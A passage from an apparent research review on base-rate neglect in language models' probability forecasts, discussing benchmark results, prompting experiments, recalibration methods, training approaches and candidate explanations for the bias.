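Both models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to how the leading systems of late 2026 behave. The results are more useful as an example of how hard it is to identify base-rate neglect in forecasting scores.

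### Overestimation, overconfidence and neglect

A forecaster overestimates if its average forecast is higher than the share of events that happen. It is overconfident if its probabilities are too extreme. For example, events it gives a 95% chance might happen only 80% of the time, and events it gives a 5% chance might happen 20% of the time. It neglects base rates if its forecasts differ too little between rare and common kinds of event.

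A forecaster can have the last fault without either of the others. Suppose half the questions are about a kind of event that happens 10% of the time, and half are about a kind that happens 90% of the time. Favourable news appears in two-thirds of the cases where the event later happens and one-third of the cases where it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Unfavourable news has a likelihood ratio of one-half.

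| How often such events happen | News | Correct forecast | Forecast that ignores the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Favourable | 18% | 67% |
| 10% | Unfavourable | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | Favourable | 95% | 67% |
| 90% | Unfavourable | 82% | 33% |

Across the whole set, events with favourable news happen 67% of the time and events with unfavourable news happen 33% of the time. The forecaster in the last column is therefore perfectly calibrated, and its average forecast of 50% is correct. Yet it gives a 67% chance to some events that have an 18% chance of happening. Its Brier score of 0.222 indicates a problem, since Bayes' rule scores 0.086 and someone who ignored the news and answered 10% or 90% according to the kind of event would score 0.09. But a score that high could have other causes, such as using the right base rates and badly misreading the news.

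The example also shows that "the base rate" can mean two things. The constant forecast uses the share of yes answers in the whole question set, while base-rate neglect in the Tom W. sense concerns the rate in each question's reference class. A model could match the overall share while ignoring the reference-class rates.

In a set where most events are unlikely, as in Lu and Zhang's, several faults produce the same high average forecast. The model may neglect low base rates, lean towards yes, or give probabilities near the middle of the scale when it is uncertain. Qwen's 33% average without news more likely came from wrong or missing base rates than from a vivid description outweighing a known base rate, since the model was given little besides the question.

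Better data could separate these explanations. If researchers assigned a base rate to the reference class of every question, they could check calibration within each class. If a model neglects base rates, its estimates should be too high for rare kinds of event and too low for common ones. If it overestimates in general, they should be too high for both. Researchers could also detect a bias towards yes by asking for the probability of each event and of its opposite, because the two answers would add up to more than 100%. Comparing forecasts made before and after the model reads the news would show whether the error was already in its prior.

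### Models that aim low

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) used the test with opposites on Google's PaLM 2 and found a lean in the other direction. The study used 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. With a simple prompt, the model gave the events an average probability of 25%, compared with 33% in the employees' market. The model had the better Brier score, 0.122 compared with 0.133.

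When Pratt and colleagues reworded each event as its opposite, the model's average probability was 60%. The averages for the original and reworded events should add up to 100% but came to only 86%, so the model gave low probabilities under either wording. They concluded that the model scored well because it gave low probabilities and most events in the set didn't happen, not because it could forecast.

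Their figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The separate scores for events that did and didn't happen imply that about 20 of the 78 happened, or 26%. Giving every event the same probability would have scored 0.19 at best, and the model scored 0.122, so it must have distinguished between the events fairly well. But its average of 25% was close to the true share partly by luck. If its estimates had reflected a base rate of about a quarter, it would also have given the opposites of these events an average of about 75%.

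Pratt and colleagues also proposed a corrected measure, which averages the Brier scores for the two outcomes as if they were equally common. The human market scored better on this measure. However, the measure penalizes forecasters for using the base rate of the question set. The best constant forecast becomes 50%, whatever the base rate, and always answering 26% scores 0.31 instead of the 0.19 it gets on the ordinary Brier score.

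More capable models also look cautious in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was also better calibrated than the market. In a sample of 100 events, the models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market, especially where market prices implied near certainty. Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models, rarely gave an extreme probability.

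That comparison covers only outcomes that came true, which makes it hard to interpret. Suppose the market puts half of all outcomes at 90% and half at 10%, while a less informed model puts half at 70% and half at 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. Among the outcomes that come true, the market's average will be 82% and the model's 58%. The model's average is lower only because the model has less information. Forecasts for the outcomes that didn't come true would help, because a model that avoids extremes would be above the market on those, while a model that leans towards no would be below it.

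The market price in the prompt already combines the base rate with most of the public evidence, so a model that answers 90% when the price is 97% hasn't necessarily given the base rate too much or too little weight. It may just not rely fully on the price. Prophet Arena is good evidence that strong models don't share Qwen and Hermes's general tendency to overestimate probabilities, but it doesn't measure how much weight strong models give to base rates.

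Retrieved news does not always make forecasts worse. Yang and colleagues compared the forecasts models made when given market prices, news, both or neither. The models did best with both and worst with neither, though market prices alone were nearly as good as both. News helped more with politics than with sports or entertainment. Several leading models beat the market when forecasting well before an event, but the market did better close to the event because it reacted faster to new information.

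The same study tested whether models recall past events correctly, which they need to do to work out base rates from memory. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but nearly all of their answers about politics and the weather were wrong.

### Overconfidence, rumours and recent news

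*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions, with summaries of up to 30 news articles for each. The models were reasonably calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance but overconfident about events they thought likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts were accurate up to about 70%, but events it rated above that happened much less often than it predicted. Qwen3 32B was nearly certain of some events that happened only half the time.

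Overconfident forecasts could come from base-rate neglect, if strong news coverage of a rare kind of event leads the model to forecast 90%. They could equally come from a model that starts at the right base rate but gives too much weight to favourable news. Calibration plots that pool all kinds of event can't distinguish the two, because a model that ignores base rates completely can still look perfectly calibrated on them.

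Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested how news affects forecasts by giving four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets. Averaged over the six topics, GPT-5's share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 63% to 66% with news, while the other three models' shares fell by two to four points. With 150 questions, changes of this size could easily be chance. Changes within topics were larger, but each topic had only 25 questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, and GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance.

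The worked examples show how news can mislead a model. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent. After reading headlines from April and May that such tariffs were "likely", it wrongly answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. On a question about whether the S&P 500 would close above 6,050, headlines about record highs likewise led a model to change its correct no to yes.

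The tariff example looks a lot like base-rate neglect, because a few striking reports displaced the model's sensible argument from past cases. But Karkar and Chopra chose their examples to illustrate failures, and they don't report how often news corrected a wrong answer in the same way. A useful model has to change its forecasts in response to some news.

In another of their examples, retrieved news led the model to use the wrong reference class. The question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that had opened its applications in March in earlier years, and correctly answered yes. The retrieved articles were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to no, still reasoning from what usually happens but for the trucking show instead of the programme.

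### Growth that stops

Models can also fail to use information they have about how a kind of event usually ends. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models to extend series of numbers that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as case counts in an epidemic. The models gave five percentiles for each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these with a measure that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold.

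On simulated epidemics, more capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −.62 between capability and accuracy. On series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +.61. In the epidemics, the stronger models detected the accelerating growth and extrapolated it further, so their highest estimates were far too high when it stopped. More capable models also made worse forecasts on real data for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, which the researchers had chosen because they knew the trend broke, and on 1,339 measles seasons that they had not selected for this reason.

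When the prompt contained only unlabelled numbers, the models couldn't know the reference class, so their errors are weak evidence of neglect. The labelled prompts are a better test. Naming the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19 and reduced it for house prices, which suggests that the models used what they knew about those cases. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests when Merrill and colleagues asked about the episodes directly. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

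This resembles Li and Rui's finding that GPT-4o could state a base rate but then didn't use it. The evidence is indirect because the study measures how errors change with capability and doesn't estimate how much weight models give to the prior. A model that can identify a crisis may also be unable to estimate how often and how soon such crises end.

In a set of simulated strategy games, Merrill and colleagues asked models to forecast the future size of a quantity and to answer a yes-or-no question about its future. The more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the fault, because a model can correctly predict that a treasury will grow and still give absurd odds that it will grow a thousandfold.

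### Changing the detail and keeping the evidence

The most direct way to test for a Tom W. effect in forecasting is to add uninformative detail or to change only the stated base rate. Lu and Zhang came close to the first test. As a control condition, they added five articles to each question, written by a language model and favouring neither outcome. The average forecast rose by 3 points for Hermes, 4 for Qwen and 7 for the cautious version of Qwen, and all three Brier scores got worse.

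In the 1973 study, the bland description of Dick led people to answer 50% whatever the base rate. The articles had a somewhat different effect, since Qwen's average was already 49% and rose to about 53%. They seem to have made the events more prominent and therefore more probable in the model's answers. The articles did provide some information, however, since a Bayesian might also raise a forecast slightly on learning that a topic was in the news.

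Lu kept the news the same and changed only the request, from asking for a forecast to asking for a scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. This fictional frame is vivid but adds no evidence. On the main set of questions, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.180 to 0.269, though one large Qwen model did slightly better. Two Claude models became underconfident and gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The frame therefore did not simply make events seem more likely, and the result is better evidence of a general sensitivity to presentation than of base-rate neglect.

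A forecasting version of the Jason test would be more conclusive. Two prompts would include the same articles, but one would state that similar events had happened in 5% of past cases and the other would say 30%. The odds implied by the model's answer should be 8.1 times as high for the second prompt, however strong the articles are. A model that answers 10% to the first prompt should therefore answer about 48% to the second, and an answer of 15% would be clear evidence of neglect.

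### Models against expert forecasters

The leading systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The best current evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments between bots and a team of ten professionals with strong records. The bots are usually language models with search tools and a program that directs their research. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain.

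Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other's. Readers can use this formula to convert the average scores into a more familiar measure.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' typical probability for what happened, compared with the professionals' |
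|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Only the best bots have almost caught up with human forecasters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

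Results on ForecastBench are similar. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark combines "market" questions from prediction platforms with "dataset" questions generated automatically from sources such as economic databases. It compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that the results of a forecasting system built from language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same of several models.

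Indistinguishable results can still differ in score. Lightning Rod, which entered its own model, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters' median ranked first that month with 69.3 points and that its model ranked fourth with 67.7. On this scale, always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. It also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, depend on standard data series rather than on the unfamiliar political situations that clients ask about. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved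 so far are mostly short-term questions and dataset questions.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these criticisms of ForecastBench are fair. They apply less to Metaculus, where professionals and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date and cited the professionals' large lead over the bots there, but that lead had almost disappeared in the 2026 results.

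The most important objection for base rates is that models may copy the market prices they are shown. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices in its prompt. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 2026, 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse than the price they saw and none had reliably beaten it. A market price of 3% already reflects how rare an event is, so a model that repeats the price can produce a forecast that reflects the base rate without using the base rate itself.

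Dataset questions can also hide base-rate neglect when the base rate is close to 50%, as it is for whether a share price will be higher next month. A model that ignored base rates completely would score almost as well on such questions as one that used them.

Good accuracy still rules out frequent large overestimates of unlikely events. Giving Nice a 25% chance when the true chance is 1% adds an average of about 0.06 to the Brier score on that question, which is large compared with the market's overall score of 0.074 on Lu and Zhang's questions. A system that regularly made such mistakes could not match professional forecasters, so the best systems must avoid them, whether by using base rates, copying market prices or correcting the model's first answer.

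Some forecasting systems also give base-rate arguments in their explanations. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a FutureSearch system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% probability, and its stated reasons included fifty years of failed attempts at a vaccine. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the system may not have reached its number the way its explanation describes, and nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

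For very rare events, even a serious error barely changes the Brier score. If an event has a 0.5% chance and a model says 2%, the forecast is four times too high, but it raises the expected score by only (0.02 − 0.005)², or about 0.0002, compared with an accurate forecast. That difference would be too small to notice among the other questions in any of these tournaments. A model could therefore match the best human forecasters overall and still overestimate the chance of every rare disaster several times over.

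## What changes the answer, and what that says about the cause

The obvious remedy for a model that gives base rates too little weight is to tell it to start from them, and the result also helps identify the cause. If the model's estimates improve, it probably had the information and wasn't using it. Otherwise, it may have the wrong base rate, or may already have been starting from it.

### Telling a model to start from the base rate

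*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Without search tools, the models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added or changed one thing. "Base Rate First" asked how often similar events had happened before and told the model to adjust from there. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. "Bayesian Reasoning" told the model to start from a prior and update it on the specific information.

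| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

The improvements in the table are small next to the models' average scores of 0.21 to 0.23, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, although the harm from Bayesian Reasoning was. A simpler analysis found both Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning significantly better than the control, but it treated about 400 forecasts per prompt as independent when they came from four models answering the same 100 questions. The main analysis is more trustworthy because it accounts for that overlap.

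Both prompts also lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 percentage points, which can improve a score by itself. If 35% of the questions resolved yes, subtracting 2.5 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score by 0.0045 without using any question's base rate.

The Bayesian result is odd, because Base Rate First also has the model start with a figure and adjust it. The spread of the forecasts helps to explain the difference. A forecast at a distance d from 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 − d + d² if it leans towards what happens and 0.25 + d + d² if it leans away. If it leans the wrong way as often as the right way, the distance worsens the score by d² on average. The published averages and standard deviations imply that Bayesian Reasoning raised the mean of d² by 0.027, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.030 by which the score got worse. The forecasts moved further from 50%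 without getting better at leaning the right way. Base Rate First raised the mean of d² by 0.012, but the score improved by 0.011, so the extra distance from 50% did tend to be in the right direction.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian prompt led the models to imitate Bayesian updating without actually doing it. Asking for a historical frequency ties the starting estimate to past cases, while asking for a prior may get only the model's first impression. GPT-4o's inflated priors in the Adam test fit this explanation. In two small Metaculus experiments with automatically optimized prompts, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did worse.

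In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added others from published research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt generators, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning changed the score by −0.004, less than either had alone, and Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning changed it by 0.000. The gains shrank even though the study reused the same 100 questions, which should have favored prompts selected partly on their earlier results. A prompt by experienced human forecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, made the score worse by 0.023.

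These experiments could also miss a real change in how much weight a model gives the prior, because some of the questions, such as whether a share price will rise, have a base rate close to 50%.

### What successful bot makers do

A survey of people who entered bots in Metaculus's Fall 2025 tournament seems to give stronger support for calculating base rates. Among the prize winners, those who said their bots calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously tended to score higher (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). About 40% of the top 15 said their bots did this, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the winners.

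The percentages imply about 32 winners. Six of the top 15 calculated base rates, and so did about one bot maker in the bottom half. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.64. The survey also checked many other practices for a correlation with scores, and if someone tests 20 useless practices at the usual threshold, on average one will look useful.

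A larger sample wouldn't establish the cause either. The top 15 spent about $1.40 on each question and the bottom half about $0.50. Someone who programs a base-rate calculation has probably also done more research, checked for bugs and run the model more times. The correlation also excludes entrants who won nothing and relies on entrants' descriptions of their own bots. A fair test would be to run the same bot with and without the calculation on randomly assigned questions.

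### Supplying the base rate

A developer can put a base rate in the prompt instead of asking the model to recall it. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* searches the web in up to ten steps and keeps a running note with a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. For ForecastBench's dataset questions, the prompt could include the past frequency of yes answers for that source and type of question. Adding it had a negligible effect. Submitting those frequencies as the forecasts gave a Brier score of about 0.174, compared with about 0.139 for the full agent, so the agent had evidently found equivalent or better information through its searches and data tools.

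Market questions gave a different result. The prompt supplied the current market price, and submitting that price unchanged scored about 0.034. Without a running note, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the price, searched for news and scored worse, at 0.045. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse than the price. These differences are within the margin of error, but they are what one would expect if the models started with a good prior and then gave too much weight to news that the price already reflected. With the running note, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved to about 0.025, and its five runs on each question agreed much more closely. Flash also improved, but GPT-5.4 didn't, and the paper gives no firm explanation for the difference.

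One way to stop a model from underusing the prior is to have a program do the arithmetic. The same paper tested a program that started from the market price (or from 50% if there was none) and added the log likelihood ratio for each batch of search results, which fixed the prior's weight at 1. The likelihood ratios came from a model's typicality ratings. On 80 questions, the starting probabilities scored 0.136, the best version of the program scored 0.117, and the agent's own updating scored 0.088.

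Even the best version worked only when every log likelihood ratio was multiplied by 0.35, which turns a likelihood ratio of 10 into 2.2. When the ratings used the raw search results without the search query or any earlier evidence, the best multiplier was 0.05, and the program got almost no information from them. Giving the prior full weight didn't make up for poor estimates of how strong the evidence was.

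An example from the paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has neglected a base rate. The agent was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, which it did not. In one run, the agent noted that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate under 1%, and gave 5%. It then learned that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised its estimate to 65%, a 35-fold increase in the odds. It finally submitted 28%, reasoning that the site used static map images and that such sites take one to three years to update.

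Renaming attempts in general were a poor reference class for a name backed by a presidential order, so the jump to 65% may not have been neglect, even though it looks like it. In one of its five runs, the agent improved its forecast when it found a better class, static websites. In the other four, it never considered how the site made its maps, so the average forecast was 57%.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

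A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its numbers afterwards. The most common method is Platt scaling:

new log odds = a × original log odds + b

The developer takes past forecasts with known outcomes and finds the values of a and b that make the corrected forecasts fit those outcomes best. An a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which helps if the model is overconfident. A negative b lowers every forecast, which helps if the model overestimates. In terms of odds, the formula raises the original odds to the power a and multiplies the result by a constant. For example, if a is 0.5 and the constant is one-half, the corrected odds are half the square root of the original odds.

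| Original forecast | Odds | Square root | Halved | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |

When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 in this way, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. That is slightly more than the 0.014 improvement from the best prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis, which used different questions.

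Platt scaling can't correct base-rate neglect that is hidden by good overall calibration. The forecaster from the previous section answers 67% after favourable news and 33% after unfavourable news, whether such events happen 10% or 90% of the time. Across all the questions, events given 67% happen 67% of the time. The best values are therefore a = 1 and b = 0, which leave the forecasts unchanged.

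*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests an extension that adds a separate constant for each source of questions:

new log odds = a × original log odds + b + source constant

If all the rare events came from one source and all the common events from another, fitting a constant for each source would produce the correct probabilities. For the rare source, the constant would divide the odds by about 9, changing 67% to 18% and 33% to 5%. For the common source, it would multiply the odds by about 9, changing 67% to 95% and 33% to 82%. The method also penalizes large constants so that a few unusual results from a small source don't distort the correction.

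But one source can contain questions with very different base rates. ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions include whether a vaccine for some disease will exist soon (about 0% resolve yes), whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1% (1%), whether a player will keep a certain rank (68%) and whether a swimming record will stand (99%). If a model answers 67% to both a vaccine question and a swimming question, the formula must return the same corrected forecast for both, because it uses only the model's forecast and the source, not the wording of the question. Rescaling also keeps forecasts from one source in their original order, so if the model gives the vaccine a higher probability than the survival of the record, the vaccine's probability will still be higher after correction.

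The gains were modest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibration brought no clear overall improvement. In preliminary results for Kimi K2.5 without market prices, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points on ForecastBench's 100-point scale, and the version with source constants added 1.80. The constants should have helped more if these agents had badly neglected the differences between sources, although neglect within a source could still be large.

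### Training on Bayes' rule and on outcomes

Training can change how the model itself makes the judgment. In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a program that used Bayes' rule to infer a traveller's preferences from earlier flight choices, a method they call Bayesian teaching. The models improved, and the skill carried over to other recommendation tasks. Models can therefore learn how to update their estimates by seeing examples of good updating, but learning to recall a base rate, such as how many students are in a field, is a separate problem.

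The alternative is to train on questions whose answers are already known. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can forecast each event at several past dates using only the news available then. Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a 50/50 forecast on a two-option question scores 0.5.

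Without news, the models could use only the question and what they already knew, and their forecasts were poor. Across the 230 test events, giving every option equal probability scored 0.771 (lower is better). Four of the 12 models did worse, with scores up to 0.896, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.650. Every model improved when it could search the news, but none matched the market's 0.498.

Ye and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to imitate the searches and forecasts of a much larger one. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, but it also made more tool calls per forecast (3.7, up from 1.4), so some of the gain probably came from doing more research. On yes-or-no questions, its score improved from 0.704 to 0.539, which is still worse than it would get by answering 50% every time.

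The way the events were chosen creates a problem for teaching base rates. To avoid trivial questions, the researchers dropped events for which the market's probability for the eventual outcome averaged above roughly 95%. If the market prices 100 events at 4% throughout, and the price is right, 96 of them won't happen and 4 will. The filter removes the 96, because the market gave "no" a probability of 96%, but keeps the 4, so every remaining event priced at 4% is one that happened. Other filters and less lopsided events will dilute this effect, but a model trained on the collection could learn to overestimate the probability of unlikely events.

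In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search for news and forecast. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy, and based the reward on each forecast's Brier score. The score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo test events. It also improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a benchmark that other researchers built, so the gains were not limited to the collection used for training.

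To find out what had improved, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained models retrieved and had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model used them. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning the evidence into probabilities more accurately.

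The trained model also did better with no articles, scoring 0.765 compared with 0.801. This comparison bears most directly on priors, but the improvement may only mean that the model stopped making confident guesses about things it didn't know, not that it learned better base rates. Its score is almost the same as the 0.771 for an equal split.

Another result may reflect better priors. A version trained on one forecast date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version trained on several. The advantage was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled, but only 0.017 in the last three days. Early forecasts rely more on priors because less news is available. They also need better judgment about weak evidence, so this comparison can't show whether the advantage came from better priors or better judgment.

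The way the reward is calculated also matters. In the usual version of this training, the model makes several forecasts for each question, and those that score above the group's average are reinforced. Many developers also divide the scores by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues proved that this step can move the probability the model learns away from the true one. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 20%. The Brier scores vary about four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the update from a "yes" four times as much. The training then acts as if the odds were 1 to 16 instead of 1 to 4, and pulls the forecast towards 6%. In the experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme but hardly affected how often the top choice was right. A model could therefore learn the wrong base rate even from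 representative data.

### Imitation of human writing

The simplest explanation for base-rate neglect in models is that people neglect base rates and models learn from what people write. The wording effect Li and Rui found fits this explanation, because texts containing "compute" or "posterior" tend to include calculations, while character sketches tend to come with a character who matches them.

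Imitation could produce the effect even if no writer had ever made a mistake about probability, because novelists don't pick their characters at random from the population. A model that had accurately learned how often things occur in texts could therefore give wrong probabilities for real people. If Adam's description has a likelihood ratio of 12, the correct probability that he studies agriculture is 33%, as worked out earlier. But if 12% of the students in such written sketches were in agriculture, because writers like a character whose studies suit him, the same description would justify 62%, which happens to be GPT-4o's answer.

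Copying human mistakes doesn't explain all the results. Unlike people, most of the models that Li and Rui tested kept to the stated base rate when the description was bland, though the original study may have been in their training data. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that most errors in their tests were unlike typical human errors.

### Training on preferred and rejected answers

Li and Rui offer a more specific conjecture. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has preferred. The standard formula gives each answer a score:

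probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Li and Rui suspect that this training by contrast leads models to judge by similarity and neglect the base rate.

Whether a model can learn base rates from pairs of answers depends on how developers choose the pairs. Imagine that 10% of the people described in a set of prompts are engineers and the rest are lawyers. If developers use the prompts as they come, "engineer" is the better answer in 10% of the pairs, and the model can still learn that engineers are rare. If they balance the pairs so that each answer is better half the time, the prior odds of "engineer" change from 1:9 to 1:1. The model can then learn how strongly a description points to engineering, but not how common engineers are. The same problem arises in medical studies that recruit equal numbers of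 sick and healthy people.

Human raters could also cause base-rate neglect without any balancing. If they find "agriculture" a more satisfying answer for a boy who loves plants, training will reward it. The model would again be imitating people, but the bias would come from their judgments instead of their writing.

The conjecture predicts that models use base rates better before preference training than after it. Imran and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion parameters that had been trained only on text prediction. In one example, they measured how the words "I prefer reading social observers." changed a model's odds of William Shakespeare versus Jane Austen as a favourite author. They compared the change in the log odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

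The slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across the smaller and larger models listed from each of five families, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only 2 to 3. The main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the expected and actual changes. It rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest Qwen model, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. A high coefficient doesn't mean the changes are large enough, because a model whose changes were always exactly half the expected size would still score 1.

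The results from pretrained models only weakly support Li and Rui's conjecture. A pretrained model that reacts too weakly to evidence seems to be the opposite of a chatbot that lets a description overwhelm the base rate, which would fit the conjecture. But the calculation sets the prior weight at 1, so it can't show whether these models neglected their priors. The slopes were also lower when the evidence was an unlikely phrase, which suggests that the slopes partly reflect wording. And none of the models had received preference training, so the rise with model size isn't evidence about its effects.

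### Metacognitive myopia

In 2024, the psychologists Florian Scholten, Tobias Rebholz and Mandy Hütter proposed a broader explanation called metacognitive myopia. The term comes from research on people who handle the information in front of them competently but fail to ask where it came from or whether it should count. They argue that language models can't monitor the quality of information or control how they use it. Scholten and colleagues list base-rate neglect among the symptoms, along with being swayed by repeated information and relying too much on frequency.

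Several forecasting results fit this account better than the others. In Lu and Zhang's study, Qwen's forecasts rose when it read more articles and improved when it read them one at a time. The agents that did worse than the market price may have counted the same news twice, once in the price and again in the search results. Checking for repeated information would avoid both errors.

The theory's weakness is that almost any mistake can count in its favour if ignoring base rates and relying on frequency are both symptoms. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that asking for self-monitoring did little. Their "Metacognition" prompt changed the Brier score by −0.005 and "Self-Critique" by −0.004, and chance could explain both. A defender of the theory could reply that a model can't monitor itself on request if it lacks the ability. Reasoning models succeed on problems that state every number,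 which suggests that longer training on checked answers can supply some of that ability.

### The pull towards common answers

Training on next-word prediction should work against base-rate neglect, because a model does best when the probability it gives each word matches that word's frequency in similar contexts. Those frequencies combine how common a word is with how well it fits. If "nurse" follows a certain kind of sentence nine times as often as "surgeon", a well-trained model will give it about nine times the probability. This is a base rate, but for words in texts rather than people in jobs.

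This pull can explain the opposite errors, where Bard repeated the 1% base rate in the mammography problem and some of the models imitating survey participants repeated the stated share of engineers. It could also explain why GPT-4o gave plausible figures when asked directly what share of students were in each field. It can't by itself explain why those figures disappeared when the prompt described Adam, unless such descriptions in text go with a very different mix of fields.

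These explanations are compatible, since a model could learn base rates from text, learn from stories that they matter little once a person's personality is described, and then get worse at using them through preference training. At present, imitation explains the most about errors with descriptions of people, and failing to discount repeated or weak evidence explains the most about errors in forecasts from news. The preference-training conjecture is the most precise but has the least direct evidence.

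### Experiments that would decide

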